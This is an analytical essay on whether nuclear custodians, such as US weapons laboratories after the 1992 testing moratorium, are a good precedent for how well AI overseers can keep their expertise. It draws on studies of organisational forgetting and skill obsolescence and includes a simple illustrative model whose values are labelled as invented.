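# Fixed and Fast-Changing Expertise: How Far Nuclear Precedents Apply to the Overseers of AI

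## What is being compared when AI overseers are likened to nuclear custodians?

Nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) both carry a risk of catastrophe, and people who write about governing AI often borrow from nuclear institutions. Several of those institutions date from the 1940s and 1950s and still operate. A custodian here is an institution with a long-term duty to keep a dangerous technology from causing a catastrophe. Nuclear custodians include the laboratories that look after US warheads and the inspectors who check that material from civilian reactors does not end up in bombs. An AI overseer is a custodian for AI, meaning a government institute, regulator or independent evaluator that must judge what AI systems can do and whether they are safe.

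Custodians depend on people who understand the technology. Those people retire and change jobs, and an institution that fails to replace what they knew can keep its budget and its legal powers while its judgements lose their worth. AI overseers may find this much harder to avoid than nuclear custodians have. Warheads change slowly, so a physicist who learned them well in 1990 still knows a great deal that is true of them. AI systems change every few months, and an evaluator who knew the best models of three years ago inside out would have to learn much of the job again. In premises:

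1. Nuclear custodians guard a technology that is mostly fixed.
2. AI overseers must keep track of a technology that is changing fast.
3. Expertise is harder to keep in a changing field than in a fixed one.
4. So nuclear precedents overstate how well institutions for AI will last.

Most of the contrast between fixed nuclear expertise and fast-changing AI expertise is open to dispute. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists rapid evolution among the features that nuclear weapons share with AI. It says that only AI has advantages that "don't plateau", which suggests that the two differ in how long further progress keeps bringing benefits rather than in whether the technology changes. The contrast also considers only one way of losing expertise, obsolescence, where the technology moves on and old knowledge stops applying. Institutions can forget skills that nobody practises and lose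 knowledge when staff leave, so a custodian of a completely fixed technology could still lose most of its expertise.

A rival claim is that AI changes fast today but does not have to. If governments enforced an AI halt, a stop to training more capable AI systems, then frontier AI, the most capable AI at a given time, would stop advancing. AI overseers would have a fixed set of dangerous systems to study, much as the weapons laboratories have had since 1992, and the nuclear precedent, including its problems, would fit them fairly well. How well would depend on the terms of the halt, since a ban on large training runs might not stop people from finding new uses for existing models.

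### The halt to nuclear testing

The United States conducted its last nuclear test explosion, Divider, under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992. It was the country's 1,054th test, and nobody had planned it as the last. Preparations for a joint US–British test were nearly complete when Congress stopped them (Kimball, 2026, *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*). Kimball dates the enactment of the test moratorium to 3 October 1992, while Los Alamos National Laboratory says it took effect on 1 October. The moratorium was meant to last nine months, but President Clinton extended it. Jill Hruby, who in 2022 headed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that runs the US weapons complex, recalled that year that few people had expected it to last indefinitely (Hruby, 2022, *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby commemorates the 30th anniversary of the Divider*).

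The halt in nuclear testing has a weaker legal basis than its length suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the 1992 law barred underground tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date, and several have. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, by 51 votes to 48, and the treaty has still not entered into force. So the moratorium depends on each president choosing to continue it.

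The government set up stockpile stewardship, a programme that assesses and maintains nuclear weapons through simulation, experiments and inspection instead of nuclear tests. The Congressional Research Service dates it to 1993, when Clinton issued the directive behind it; Hruby dates it to 1996, after Clinton signed the treaty. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it was unclear at the start whether the approach would work, or for how long. An AI halt could easily also begin as a pause of uncertain length, which would make it hard for institutions to decide whether to train successors.

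The moratorium may not last much longer. President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reported that a senior official said the country was ready to carry out such tests, and Salem (2026), in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, reported that the same official defended the preparations in August. Kimball cites an internal NNSA plan to carry out the president's directive before the end of 2028, but adds that neither the White House nor the agency has explained what kind of test it means. Meanwhile, Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, reported that Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has urged the nuclear states to keep strictly to their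 voluntary moratoria.

### Who oversees AI, and what they must judge

The clearest examples of AI overseers are government institutes such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute. Their staff have to judge what harm a model could help someone do, such as carrying out a cyberattack, and whether it stays within its instructions. Much of the skill lies in deciding whether a model that does badly on a test lacks the ability or whether the test failed to bring it out.

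A regulator spends more of its time on evidence that others have produced. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, has to decide whether developers have dealt adequately with the risks of their models. Developers can present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and a reviewer can find flaws in that argument only by knowing how such systems fail. Independent evaluators, which include non-profit groups and private firms, need the testing skills of an institute. They usually depend on the developer for access, so they must also be able to tell when that access is too limited to support a conclusion.

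*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, a 2025 proposal for supervising a single project to build human-level AI, uses two US nuclear bodies as models: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members must by law be respected experts in nuclear safety. But it isn't obvious whom an AI overseer should hire. As the paper concedes, there is far less agreement on what counts as expertise in AI, especially in its large-scale risks, and a strong publication record in machine learning does not prove it. This problem comes before the problem of keeping expertise, because an institution that cannot define its expertise will have difficulty noticing when that expertise is gone.

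*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that scientists have a fairly good sense of the risks of current frontier AI but a weaker sense of the risks of future generations. AI overseers therefore best understand systems that newer ones will replace.

### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, store and copy without loss, such as the flour weight, oven temperature and baking time in a bread recipe. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people learn by doing the work with others and that documents do not fully capture. For example, a baker feels by hand whether dough has been kneaded enough, and most bakers learned this beside someone who already knew how.

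Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, takes her definitions from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who describe tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Some tacit knowledge is merely unwritten. Carrigan's example is Iran's centrifuge programme, whose engineers had the materials and plenty of information but still lost many machines until they traced the failures to how technicians handled the parts during assembly. Once they knew the cause, a single line in a manual would have covered it. Other skills may be impossible to put into words, and Carrigan thinks these are best taught in person. She notes that this applies to maintaining an existing stockpile as well as to building weapons.

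Explicit knowledge survives the departure of the people who wrote it down, so a custodian with good archives is most at risk of losing what its staff know but have never recorded. Nuclear custodians are like bakers who stop baking and lose their feel for dough. AI overseers are more like bakers whose flour and oven change every few months. They stay in practice, but the old recipe now makes bad bread and some of their feel for dough is wrong too. It is far from clear which group loses more.

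Carrigan also describes how countries have acquired tacit knowledge they lacked. Successful nuclear programmes sent their own scientists to laboratories abroad and brought them home, and almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. Five South African laboratory heads, for instance, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. An AI overseer could try something similar by placing its staff for a time with the companies that build the models, although what they learn will become outdated faster than nuclear knowledge does.

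### What researchers have drawn from the nuclear case

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works from the small literature on nuclear lessons for AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, then read titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations for AI, or only argued for extending existing international law to cover particular military uses.

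Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. One group covers the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed postwar plans for international control. Another deals with strategy between rival powers, including arms races and deterrence. A third asks which international institutions or treaties AI governance might copy, and the IAEA is both the model proposed most often and the one criticised most often. The newest group looks to nuclear power regulation for ways to make AI developers manage risk at the national level.

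Hatz reports that critics of the analogy object, among other things, that AI develops unpredictably and faster than institutions can respond. She replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a different situation precisely. It also shows what failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because serious people once discussed proposals just as ambitious. People can learn something even from finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

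This seems right for the uses Hatz has in mind, but it helps little with expertise. Someone who expects AI oversight to stay competent because nuclear custody has done so for decades is making a forecast, which is only as reliable as the two cases are similar in whatever made nuclear competence last. Hatz allows that transferring a policy directly requires a closer match than her three uses do.

None of the 43 works, so far as Hatz reports them, treats the retention of expertise. The closest is a recommendation in the group on domestic regulation, which she draws from Judge, Nitzberg and Russell and from Stein and colleagues, that a regulator should have deep technical expertise of its own. This leaves open how the regulator would still have that expertise ten years later. Her search may have missed relevant work, since the keywords she gives as examples ("arms control", "IAEA", "nonproliferation"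 and the like) lean towards treaties and agencies and would be poorly suited to finding studies of weapons laboratories. But critics of the analogy have passed over the subject too. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) bases its case on AI's generality, the lack of any input as easy to withhold as plutonium, and a strategic value that comes in degrees, and does not discuss whether anyone would still understand the technology.

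### Four kinds of nuclear custodian

"Nuclear custodian" covers several jobs, and each of them resembles a different part of overseeing AI.

Staff at the weapons laboratories have expertise in the weapons themselves. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia together have about 35,600 permanent employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), though not all of them work on weapons. Every year the laboratories' directors and the head of US Strategic Command assess the safety, reliability and performance of the stockpile for the president and Congress. The comparable task in AI is to judge how a particular system would behave in circumstances that nobody can responsibly test. The comparison is imperfect because Los Alamos and Livermore designed the warheads they now assess. In AI, developers both build and assess systems, while a government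 institute assesses systems built by others and must find another way to gain the understanding that designers acquire through their work. Hatz mentions no work that draws on stockpile stewardship, which is odd, given that it is the best-known attempt to preserve expertise without the activity that produced it.

Reactor regulators such as the NRC decide whether an operator has shown that its plant is safe enough. The AI counterpart is the scrutiny of safety cases, where researchers have borrowed freely from nuclear regulation. Hatz describes a proposal for "affirmative safety", under which an AI developer would have to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance. She finds this group of works rather optimistic. But a reactor runs for decades, so a regulator who takes years to understand one type has plenty of time to use that knowledge.

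Safeguards inspectors, chiefly those of the IAEA, check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. For AI, the equivalent would be keeping track of advanced chips and the data centres that hold them. AI Frontiers doubts that this can work, citing large-scale smuggling of chips to China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues the opposite, because although a trained model may be intangible, training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy. On 2025 trends, the largest training runs of 2030 would draw five gigawatts. Either way, chip inspectors need different expertise from model testers. They can do their job well without knowing how the latest model behaves, so fast progress in models threatens their competence much less.

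The test-ban treaty's organisation runs a worldwide system to detect nuclear explosions, and small ones are the hard cases. US officials say that data from a seismic station in Kazakhstan show a Chinese test in June 2020 with a yield of about ten tons of TNT. Kimball recounts that the organisation has said the data do not settle whether the event was a nuclear explosion. Monitors are still refining their methods, although nuclear explosions are decades old. On 30 September 2026 NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests. Under an AI halt, somebody would similarly have to look for hidden training runs, and would need to know how small a run could still produce a forbidden system. If algorithmic progress continued, so that the same capability took less computation, that size would keep shrinking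 and the monitors' knowledge would go out of date even though frontier development had officially stopped.

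## In what ways does an institution lose expertise?

Institutions lose expertise when people leave (turnover), when people stay but stop practising a skill (forgetting), and when the technology changes (obsolescence). Obsolescence can leave staff wrong about current systems even if they remember everything they learned and use it every day.

If three of the ten people who test AI models for a government institute leave for a developer, the institute loses expertise through turnover. If the other seven spend two years drafting policy and then struggle to design a good test, they have forgotten. If they instead go on testing every week with methods that no longer bring out what the newest models can do, their knowledge is obsolete. Each of these leads to bad judgements, so someone reading the institute's reports might not be able to tell which had happened, but they need different remedies.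 An institute can prepare for turnover by keeping good records and having successors work alongside people who are about to leave, and it can prevent forgetting with regular exercises. These measures do little against obsolescence, and good records can do harm if newcomers learn outdated methods from them. To keep their knowledge current, staff have to keep learning about new systems, which they can do only if someone gives them access.

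In a field that changes little, institutions lose expertise mainly through turnover and forgetting. Warhead designers, for instance, can no longer practise the part of their work that led to a nuclear test, and many have retired. In a fast-changing field such as AI, the main causes are turnover and knowledge becoming outdated.

A static technology does not make people forget, so two nuclear institutions with equally static technologies can face quite different losses of expertise. The operators of a nuclear power station may run the same reactor for thirty years, and they stay in practice because they run it every day. Weapons designers are at risk of forgetting mainly because governments stopped an activity, not because warhead designs are fixed.

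### Forgetting in shipyards and aircraft plants

Economists have measured forgetting mostly in factories, because hours of labour are easier to measure than judgement. They start from the learning curve, the tendency of workers to need less time per unit as they build more. A standard example is the Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. According to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on this research, the time to build a ship fell about eightfold as the yards gained experience.

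The usual formula for the curve is y = a·Q^b, where y is a measure of performance such as hours per ship, Q is the number of ships the yard has built so far, and a and b are constants that economists estimate from data. The formula has no term for forgetting, so a ship finished three years ago counts for as much as one finished last week, and a yard that closed for a year would resume where it had left off.

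Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, tested that assumption on the wartime yards. Their test replaces Q, cumulative output, with a stock of experience that grows with every ship and shrinks by some percentage every month. If the best estimate of the shrinkage is zero, the ordinary formula is right. They found that knowledge gained through production depreciated rapidly, and that cumulative output significantly overstated how much of it lasted. César Hidalgo, a researcher quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate of the loss at 15 to 25 per cent a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would have between 3 and 14 per cent of its experience left after a year.

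Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, later studied the same yards using a new dataset built from original records in the US National Archives. He found far lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". His records were detailed enough to control for changes in what each yard was building. Without that control, the extra hours needed to build a more complicated ship look like forgetting. Hidalgo reads Thompson's result as a loss of 3 to 6 per cent a month and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true only at the top of the range. At 3 per cent a month it would take almost two years, and Thompson does not rule out that the yards forgot nothing.

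The cost of building one more plane sometimes rises during a production run, although the learning curve implies that it should fall. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's production of its L-1011 airliner and argued that forgetting was an important reason for the rise.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, reply that simpler explanations work at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski knew what tended to go wrong on an assembly line because they had analysed the costs of the MD-80 as economists at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, they first compared costs before and after strikes at both companies. During a strike, supervisors and managers replaced the ordinary workers, who got out of practice. Costs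 rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to normal. This is consistent with individuals becoming rusty, and it leaves little room for the organisation as a whole to have lost its knowledge.

They then built a statistical model of production that included strikes, parts shortages, and aircraft that airlines had grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because airlines may demand spare parts that the manufacturer has to pull from unfinished planes. The model tracked the actual costs of the MD-80 closely, including a period when costs rose as the company expanded output. For the L-1011, they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure, which makes that result weaker, but the apparent role of forgetting shrank there too.

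These disputes leave the amount that organisations forget very uncertain, and neither side's evidence transfers easily to a custodian. The strikes ended, and experienced people kept building planes throughout them. Kleiner and colleagues show that an organisation can get through an interruption if some of its members stay in practice. Over a halt of thirty years, though, a loss too small to notice in a factory's accounts adds up. A laboratory that lost 3 per cent of its remaining experience each year and replaced none of it would have about 40 per cent of the original left by the end.

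Economists generally use "organisational forgetting" for any loss of production experience, so a high rate in a shipyard may partly reflect welders leaving rather than getting out of practice. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, tried to separate the two using data on ambulance companies and their staff. They found that the companies did lose experience, and that a sizeable decay in individual skills contributed. This is probably better evidence about custodians than the shipyard data, since ambulance crews, like custodians, have to combine written procedures with judgement. It suggests that an institution can lose expertise even if nobody leaves.

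### Obsolescence in technical careers

Factory studies are poorly suited to measuring obsolescence because they need a product that stays much the same. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) instead measures it through changes in the skills employers ask for. The paper uses 22.7 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019 and a list of about 15,000 skills, from "problem-solving" to particular programming languages. For each occupation, it calculates the share of advertisements that mentioned each skill in each year, then adds up the absolute changes in those shares. An occupation would score zero if every skill's share stayed the same.

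The average score was 3.0. Computer occupations scored 4.8, the highest of any professional group, and school teachers scored 1.6. In 2019, 47 per cent of computing and mathematical jobs required at least one skill that had been absent or very rare in 2007. About 16 per cent of advertisements for such jobs in 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash.

Deming and Noray also scored university subjects by the jobs that recent graduates held. Computing came first, at 4.06. A category that combines nuclear technology with industrial radiology and biological technology scored 2.62, the same as the liberal arts and below the average. This gives limited support to the contrast between a mostly fixed nuclear field and a fast-moving computing one. The category is broad, and few of its graduates can have gone on to design weapons. The ratio between the two scores, about one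 and a half, is also much smaller than people who make the contrast tend to imply.

Employers also wanted new skills from experienced workers. In computing and engineering, around 41 per cent of advertisements listed new skills, and the share was roughly the same for beginners as for people with twelve or more years of experience. In other occupations, the share was 29 per cent for entry-level jobs and 24 per cent for jobs that required at least four years of experience. If AI oversight is like other technical work, its senior staff will have to learn new methods about as often as its recruits do.

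To explain what this does to pay, Deming and Noray treat a career as a race between learning and obsolescence. In year t a worker earns

w · (H + (t − 1)·a) · (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

where w is the wage rate in that career, H is what the worker learned in education, a is what the worker learns in each year on the job, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. The middle term grows with experience and the last term shrinks. Suppose that w and H are both 1 and that a is 0.1. A worker in the eleventh year would then earn 1.63 if 2 per cent of tasks were new each year, and only 0.70 if 10 per cent were. The second worker has learned just as much as the first, but most of it no longer applies.

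The formula implies that pay will grow more slowly with age in fast-changing careers, and US survey data from 2009 to 2017 support this. Early in their careers, graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45 per cent more than the comparison group of other graduates, but by age 50 this premium had fallen to 33 per cent. The decline came with the job rather than the degree. Among people in technical jobs without a technical degree, the premium fell from almost 40 per cent to 20 per cent within a decade, while it grew for computing and engineering graduates in other kinds of work.

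Pay is an indirect measure of competence, and slower pay growth could have other causes. Deming and Noray accept that differences in training and career ladders must explain some of it. Their best answer comes from older newspaper advertisements. Between 1974 and 1978, when technical jobs were changing slowly, technical workers aged 23 to 26 had almost no pay advantage over older colleagues after adjusting for the general effect of age. The advantage rose to 18 per cent in the next five years and 24 per cent in the five after that, as computers spread through workplaces. It fell to 8 per cent by the late 1990s, when skill requirements were changing more slowly. Career ladders would have to have changed in the same pattern to explain this, which seems unlikely.

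Still, people whose skills become obsolete can learn new ones. Deming and Noray cite work by Horton and Tambe showing that after Apple announced it would no longer support Flash, demand for Flash skills collapsed, but the programmers' wages did not suffer because they quickly learned other skills. They could do so because the new tools were available to anyone. An AI overseer's staff may learn just as quickly and still fall behind if developers do not let them work with new models.

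Obsolescence also drives people out of technical work. At 26, 59 per cent of computing and engineering graduates worked in computing or engineering, but by 50 only 41 per cent did. Most of the drop came from moves into management outside technical fields. Deming and Noray argue that fast learners have the most reason to leave, because what they learn accumulates in a slow-changing career but keeps going out of date in a fast-changing one. Consistent with this, graduates who scored one standard deviation above average on a test of cognitive ability were 4.9 percentage points more likely than average to work in a technical job at 23, but only 1.6 points more likely at 34. An AI overseer might therefore lose the people who are best at keeping up with the field.

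### A simple model with invented numbers

An equation makes it easier to see how the different losses combine. The one below is an illustration, and all the values in it are invented. Let K be the average competence of an institution's staff, from 0 (nobody can do the work) to 1 (everybody can do all of it). The yearly change in K is

dK/dt = q·r + L − (q + f + d)·K

Here q is turnover, the share of staff who leave and are replaced each year, r is the competence of recruits when they arrive, and L is what staff learn on the job in a year. Each year staff lose a fraction f of existing competence to forgetting and a fraction d to obsolescence. Turnover appears twice because people who leave take away q·K and recruits bring in q·r. Its net effect is q·(r − K), so turnover reduces competence only when recruits know less than the average member of staff.

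Competence stops changing when gains equal losses. Setting dK/dt to zero gives the level at which it settles:

K = (q·r + L) / (q + f + d)

If a shock pushes the institution away from that level, for example because a dozen senior people retire at once, half the gap closes in ln 2/(q + f + d) years. Because the same sum of loss rates appears in both formulas, high loss rates lower the level that a given amount of learning can sustain and make the institution adjust faster, whether it is recovering or declining.

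| Institution | q | r | L | f | d | Settles at | Half-life of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratory without tests | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | 6.9 years |
| AI overseer with good access | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 1.4 years |
| AI overseer cut off from new models | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 1.4 years |

The laboratory loses one person in twenty each year, and its recruits know nothing about weapons because universities do not teach weapons design. Its knowledge does not become obsolete, but skills fade slowly for lack of tests. The overseer loses one person in five each year, and 30 per cent of what its staff know goes out of date. But its recruits arrive from universities and AI companies already knowing most of the job, and its staff learn a great deal from each new model. If developers stop giving the overseer access, only the amount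 its staff learn from new models (L) changes.

With good access, the overseer is far more competent than the laboratory, even though its total rate of loss is five times as high. Its staff and recruits replace what it loses, so it depends on constant learning. Once cut off, it falls from 0.92 towards 0.42, with half of that fall in the first seventeen months. A laboratory that was fully competent on the day testing stopped would eventually lose the same amount, falling from 1 to 0.50, but would take almost seven years to get halfway. Two years after the shock, the laboratory would be at 0.91 and the overseer at 0.60. An institution in a moving field can therefore be more competent than one in a static field, but it loses that competence much faster when learning stops, and its funders have much less time to notice.

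If turnover doubled, the laboratory's competence would settle at 0.33 instead of 0.50, but the cut-off overseer's would rise from 0.42 to 0.53, because its recruits from AI companies would know more than the staff they joined. Turnover may be the main way an institute without access gains current knowledge, although people often treat high turnover as a weakness of AI institutes. This works only while someone outside is still learning, which an AI halt might change.

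The result for the laboratory depends heavily on f, for which the shipyard and aircraft studies give different values. If its staff forgot nothing, the laboratory would settle at 1. If they forgot 3 per cent a month, the low end of Hidalgo's reading of Thompson, f would be about 0.37 and the laboratory would settle at 0.12. That rate is probably too high for weapons laboratories, whose staff still do experiments and simulations, whereas an idle shipyard builds nothing. Nobody can therefore work out from factory data how much expertise a laboratory without tests has lost.

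The equation treats the loss rates as independent, although the careers that Deming and Noray studied suggest that a high d raises q and that fast learners are the most likely to leave. It also uses an average, so it doesn't distinguish an institution where everyone is half competent from one where half the staff know everything and the rest know nothing, and it doesn't show when only one person holds a vital skill. Finally, it treats all lost knowledge as harmful. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* recommends that companies deliberately forget some of what they know. This applies well to AI overseers, because a tester who trusts an outdated method and declares a dangerous model safe does more damage than one who admits to having no method.

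The equation's most serious omission is teaching. L is the same however little the staff know, so an institution that had lost all its expertise would still climb back to its old level. That is implausible for tacit knowledge, which people learn by working beside someone who already has it. If learning is instead proportional to existing competence, so that L becomes 0.05·K, the laboratory's competence falls by half about every fourteen years and never settles above zero. Once the last person who knows the work has gone, hiring more people will not restore that competence.

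## What happened to weapons expertise after nuclear testing stopped?

Evidence of how much judgement the weapons laboratories have lost since 1992 has to come from the laboratories and the people who have studied them. The boldest claim came three years after the last US test, when the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design ceased and no new generation learned the work, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense "have been uninvented". MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

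They challenge the usual objection to abolishing nuclear weapons, that nobody can unlearn how to make them. The objection is sound only if the knowledge consists of physics and instructions, much of which has been public for decades and would survive in libraries even if every laboratory closed. If designing a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, that knowledge can die out with the people who hold it. After a break of, say, two generations, a government would still have the drawings and reports but would have to reinvent the weapon rather than copy it.

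A weaker version of the argument, which MacKenzie and Spinardi call accidental uninvention, applies to the United States because it still has its warheads. A country keeps its weapons but stops testing them. The weapons change as they age and as technicians replace parts, and someone has to decide whether each change matters. Meanwhile, the people who learned from tests how to judge this retire. The country ends up with weapons that its experts can no longer judge with much authority, although nobody chose to disarm.

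### What the designers described

The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories, most of them at Los Alamos and Livermore. The sociologists had no security clearance, and they asked how people designed weapons, not about the features of any particular weapon. The interviews they list took place between 1989 and 1991, so the designers were describing their work before testing stopped.

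By then designers had some of the fastest computers in the world and programs of up to a million lines to help with that work, but they said that the programs left out important physics. One designer thought that a program explained at best 95 per cent of what happened, and sometimes only 50 per cent. The designers therefore checked every new program against the results of earlier tests and adjusted it until the two agreed. Even then, they counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the explosive energy released came within 25 per cent of it. Agreement with a test did not prove that a program was right, because different models could fit the same test and still give different answers for a weapon in other conditions.

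Designers filled the gap with what they called "judgement", an experienced person's sense of which parts of a program to trust and which small changes to worry about. One interviewee had tried to write all of this down in a classified textbook but could not, because the subject was "too dynamic". Newcomers learned by working beside senior designers, who also reviewed their results. A physicist with a suitable background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

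A custodian needs this skill even if it never designs another weapon. Some of the thousands of parts in a warhead get nicked or scratched during manufacture and assembly. It would cost too much to throw away or fully test every scratched part, so the factories sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided which defects mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon. The designers relied on what they had learned from earlier nuclear tests instead of setting off a new one for each scratch.

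MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this testimony may be biased, since some weapons scientists were campaigning against a complete ban on testing and it suited them to say that their judgement depended on tests. They reply that neither the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who had some reason to defend their programs, denied the importance of judgement. That seems a fair answer, but they have less to say about another problem. Most of the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. Larger and simpler weapons leave more room for error, so how much judgement a laboratory needs depends partly on which weapons it maintains.

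### Countries that had to relearn the work

If documents were enough, a country with a good description of a working bomb should have been able to build one faster than its inventors did. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked at how later programmes fared.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Tried to copy an earlier design | Had staff from an earlier design team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
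| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No evidence of it | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No evidence of it | No |

The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow, and Stalin gave the project enormous priority. It still took slightly longer than the American project. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, named 70 people he wanted for the first Soviet weapons centre, officials asked why he needed so many. He turned out to need many times that number. By his account, the information from Fuchs did little to reduce the experimental work.

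Britain had documents and over twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos during the war. When the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, these scientists helped to write a working manual from memory, hoping it would spare Britain most of what the Americans had gone through. In 1944 planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The British set out to copy the American design but ended up changing it. Their Los Alamos veterans had not worked on everything there, and knowing what a finished component should be like was not enough to know how to make it.

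Later cases are less well documented but support the same conclusion. According to US officials, China gave Pakistan a complete, proven design, but Pakistan still needed several years to master it. Iraq had trained scientists, plenty of money and a great deal of foreign equipment, but by 1991, after some fifteen years, it had not built a weapon. An Israeli air raid in 1981 and a shortage of skilled people both held the programme back.

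The laboratory at Livermore, founded in 1952, allows a comparison within one country. It had access to the documents Los Alamos had produced, but few of its staff had designed a weapon and relations between the two laboratories were poor. Its first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, and it had no success until March 1955. This was partly because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so the failures do not measure the value of the missing experience very well.

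The table doesn't measure the difficulty of design either, because every country on it had to produce its own nuclear material as well as a weapon, and nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The sociologists also concede that later programmes had the large advantage of knowing that a weapon could be built. People reinventing weapons after a long halt would know this too.

The histories are good evidence that documents leave out part of what designers know. They are much weaker evidence of how fast expertise decays, because the Soviet and Chinese teams had never had the skill. A laboratory during a testing halt still has some of its old staff, its computers and its files, so the closest precedent is an earlier American halt.

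### The first moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain voluntarily stopped testing in 1958 for about three years. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that designers relied more on their computer programs during the pause and came to trust them more, especially towards the end, when some senior people left. One staff member said of the programs that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated some effects of ageing, which threw doubt on many of the weapons in the stockpile.

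Most of the designers who stopped testing in 1958 were still there in 1961, and they had probably not forgotten much in three years. But their confidence rose without tests to check it, so nobody in the laboratory could tell that an important prediction was wrong. The people involved believe they now understand the ageing effects that surprised them, but they also say that the weapons of that period were more forgiving than later ones.

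Some of them expected the same problem to return. When 22 leading current and former members of Los Alamos met in 1993 to discuss the laboratory's future, one predicted there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", especially if the design was their own or they wanted to please someone in Washington.

### Los Alamos after the last test

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied Livermore from the inside, divides weapons designers into three generations. The first invented the weapons and the second refined them through regular tests. Gusterson told Caldicott in *Designed for death* that life at the laboratory up to 1992 revolved around designing and testing, and that the scientists lived to make weapons smaller and lighter. The third generation learns the work through simulation, from people who once tested. Gusterson (2005) describes its science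 as involution, meaning the work grows more intricate within a narrower space. Replacing one glue with another in an old warhead can frighten a design team. The team also has to use present-day physics to interpret test data that has been in filing cabinets since the 1950s.

Gusterson's third generation works hard on difficult problems, but they are problems of maintaining weapons that others made. This is a different worry from uninvention.

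Learning at Los Alamos did not end abruptly when nuclear testing stopped, but for a few years the laboratory nearly stopped hiring. It shrank from about 15,600 employees to under 12,500 between 1993 and 1995. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise, set up by Congress and usually called the Chiles Commission, found that Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers from 1993 to 1996 and lost more than 400. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (McNamara, 2006) quotes these figures and a geophysicist who remembered the whole place as being "in free-fall", with people advising each other to abandon their houses because nobody would buy them.

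Few people ever had the critical judgement. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another estimated about seventy, with forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos. The estimates probably differ because one man defined a good designer more strictly than the other. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected that the same interviewees would have given much lower numbers by 1994.

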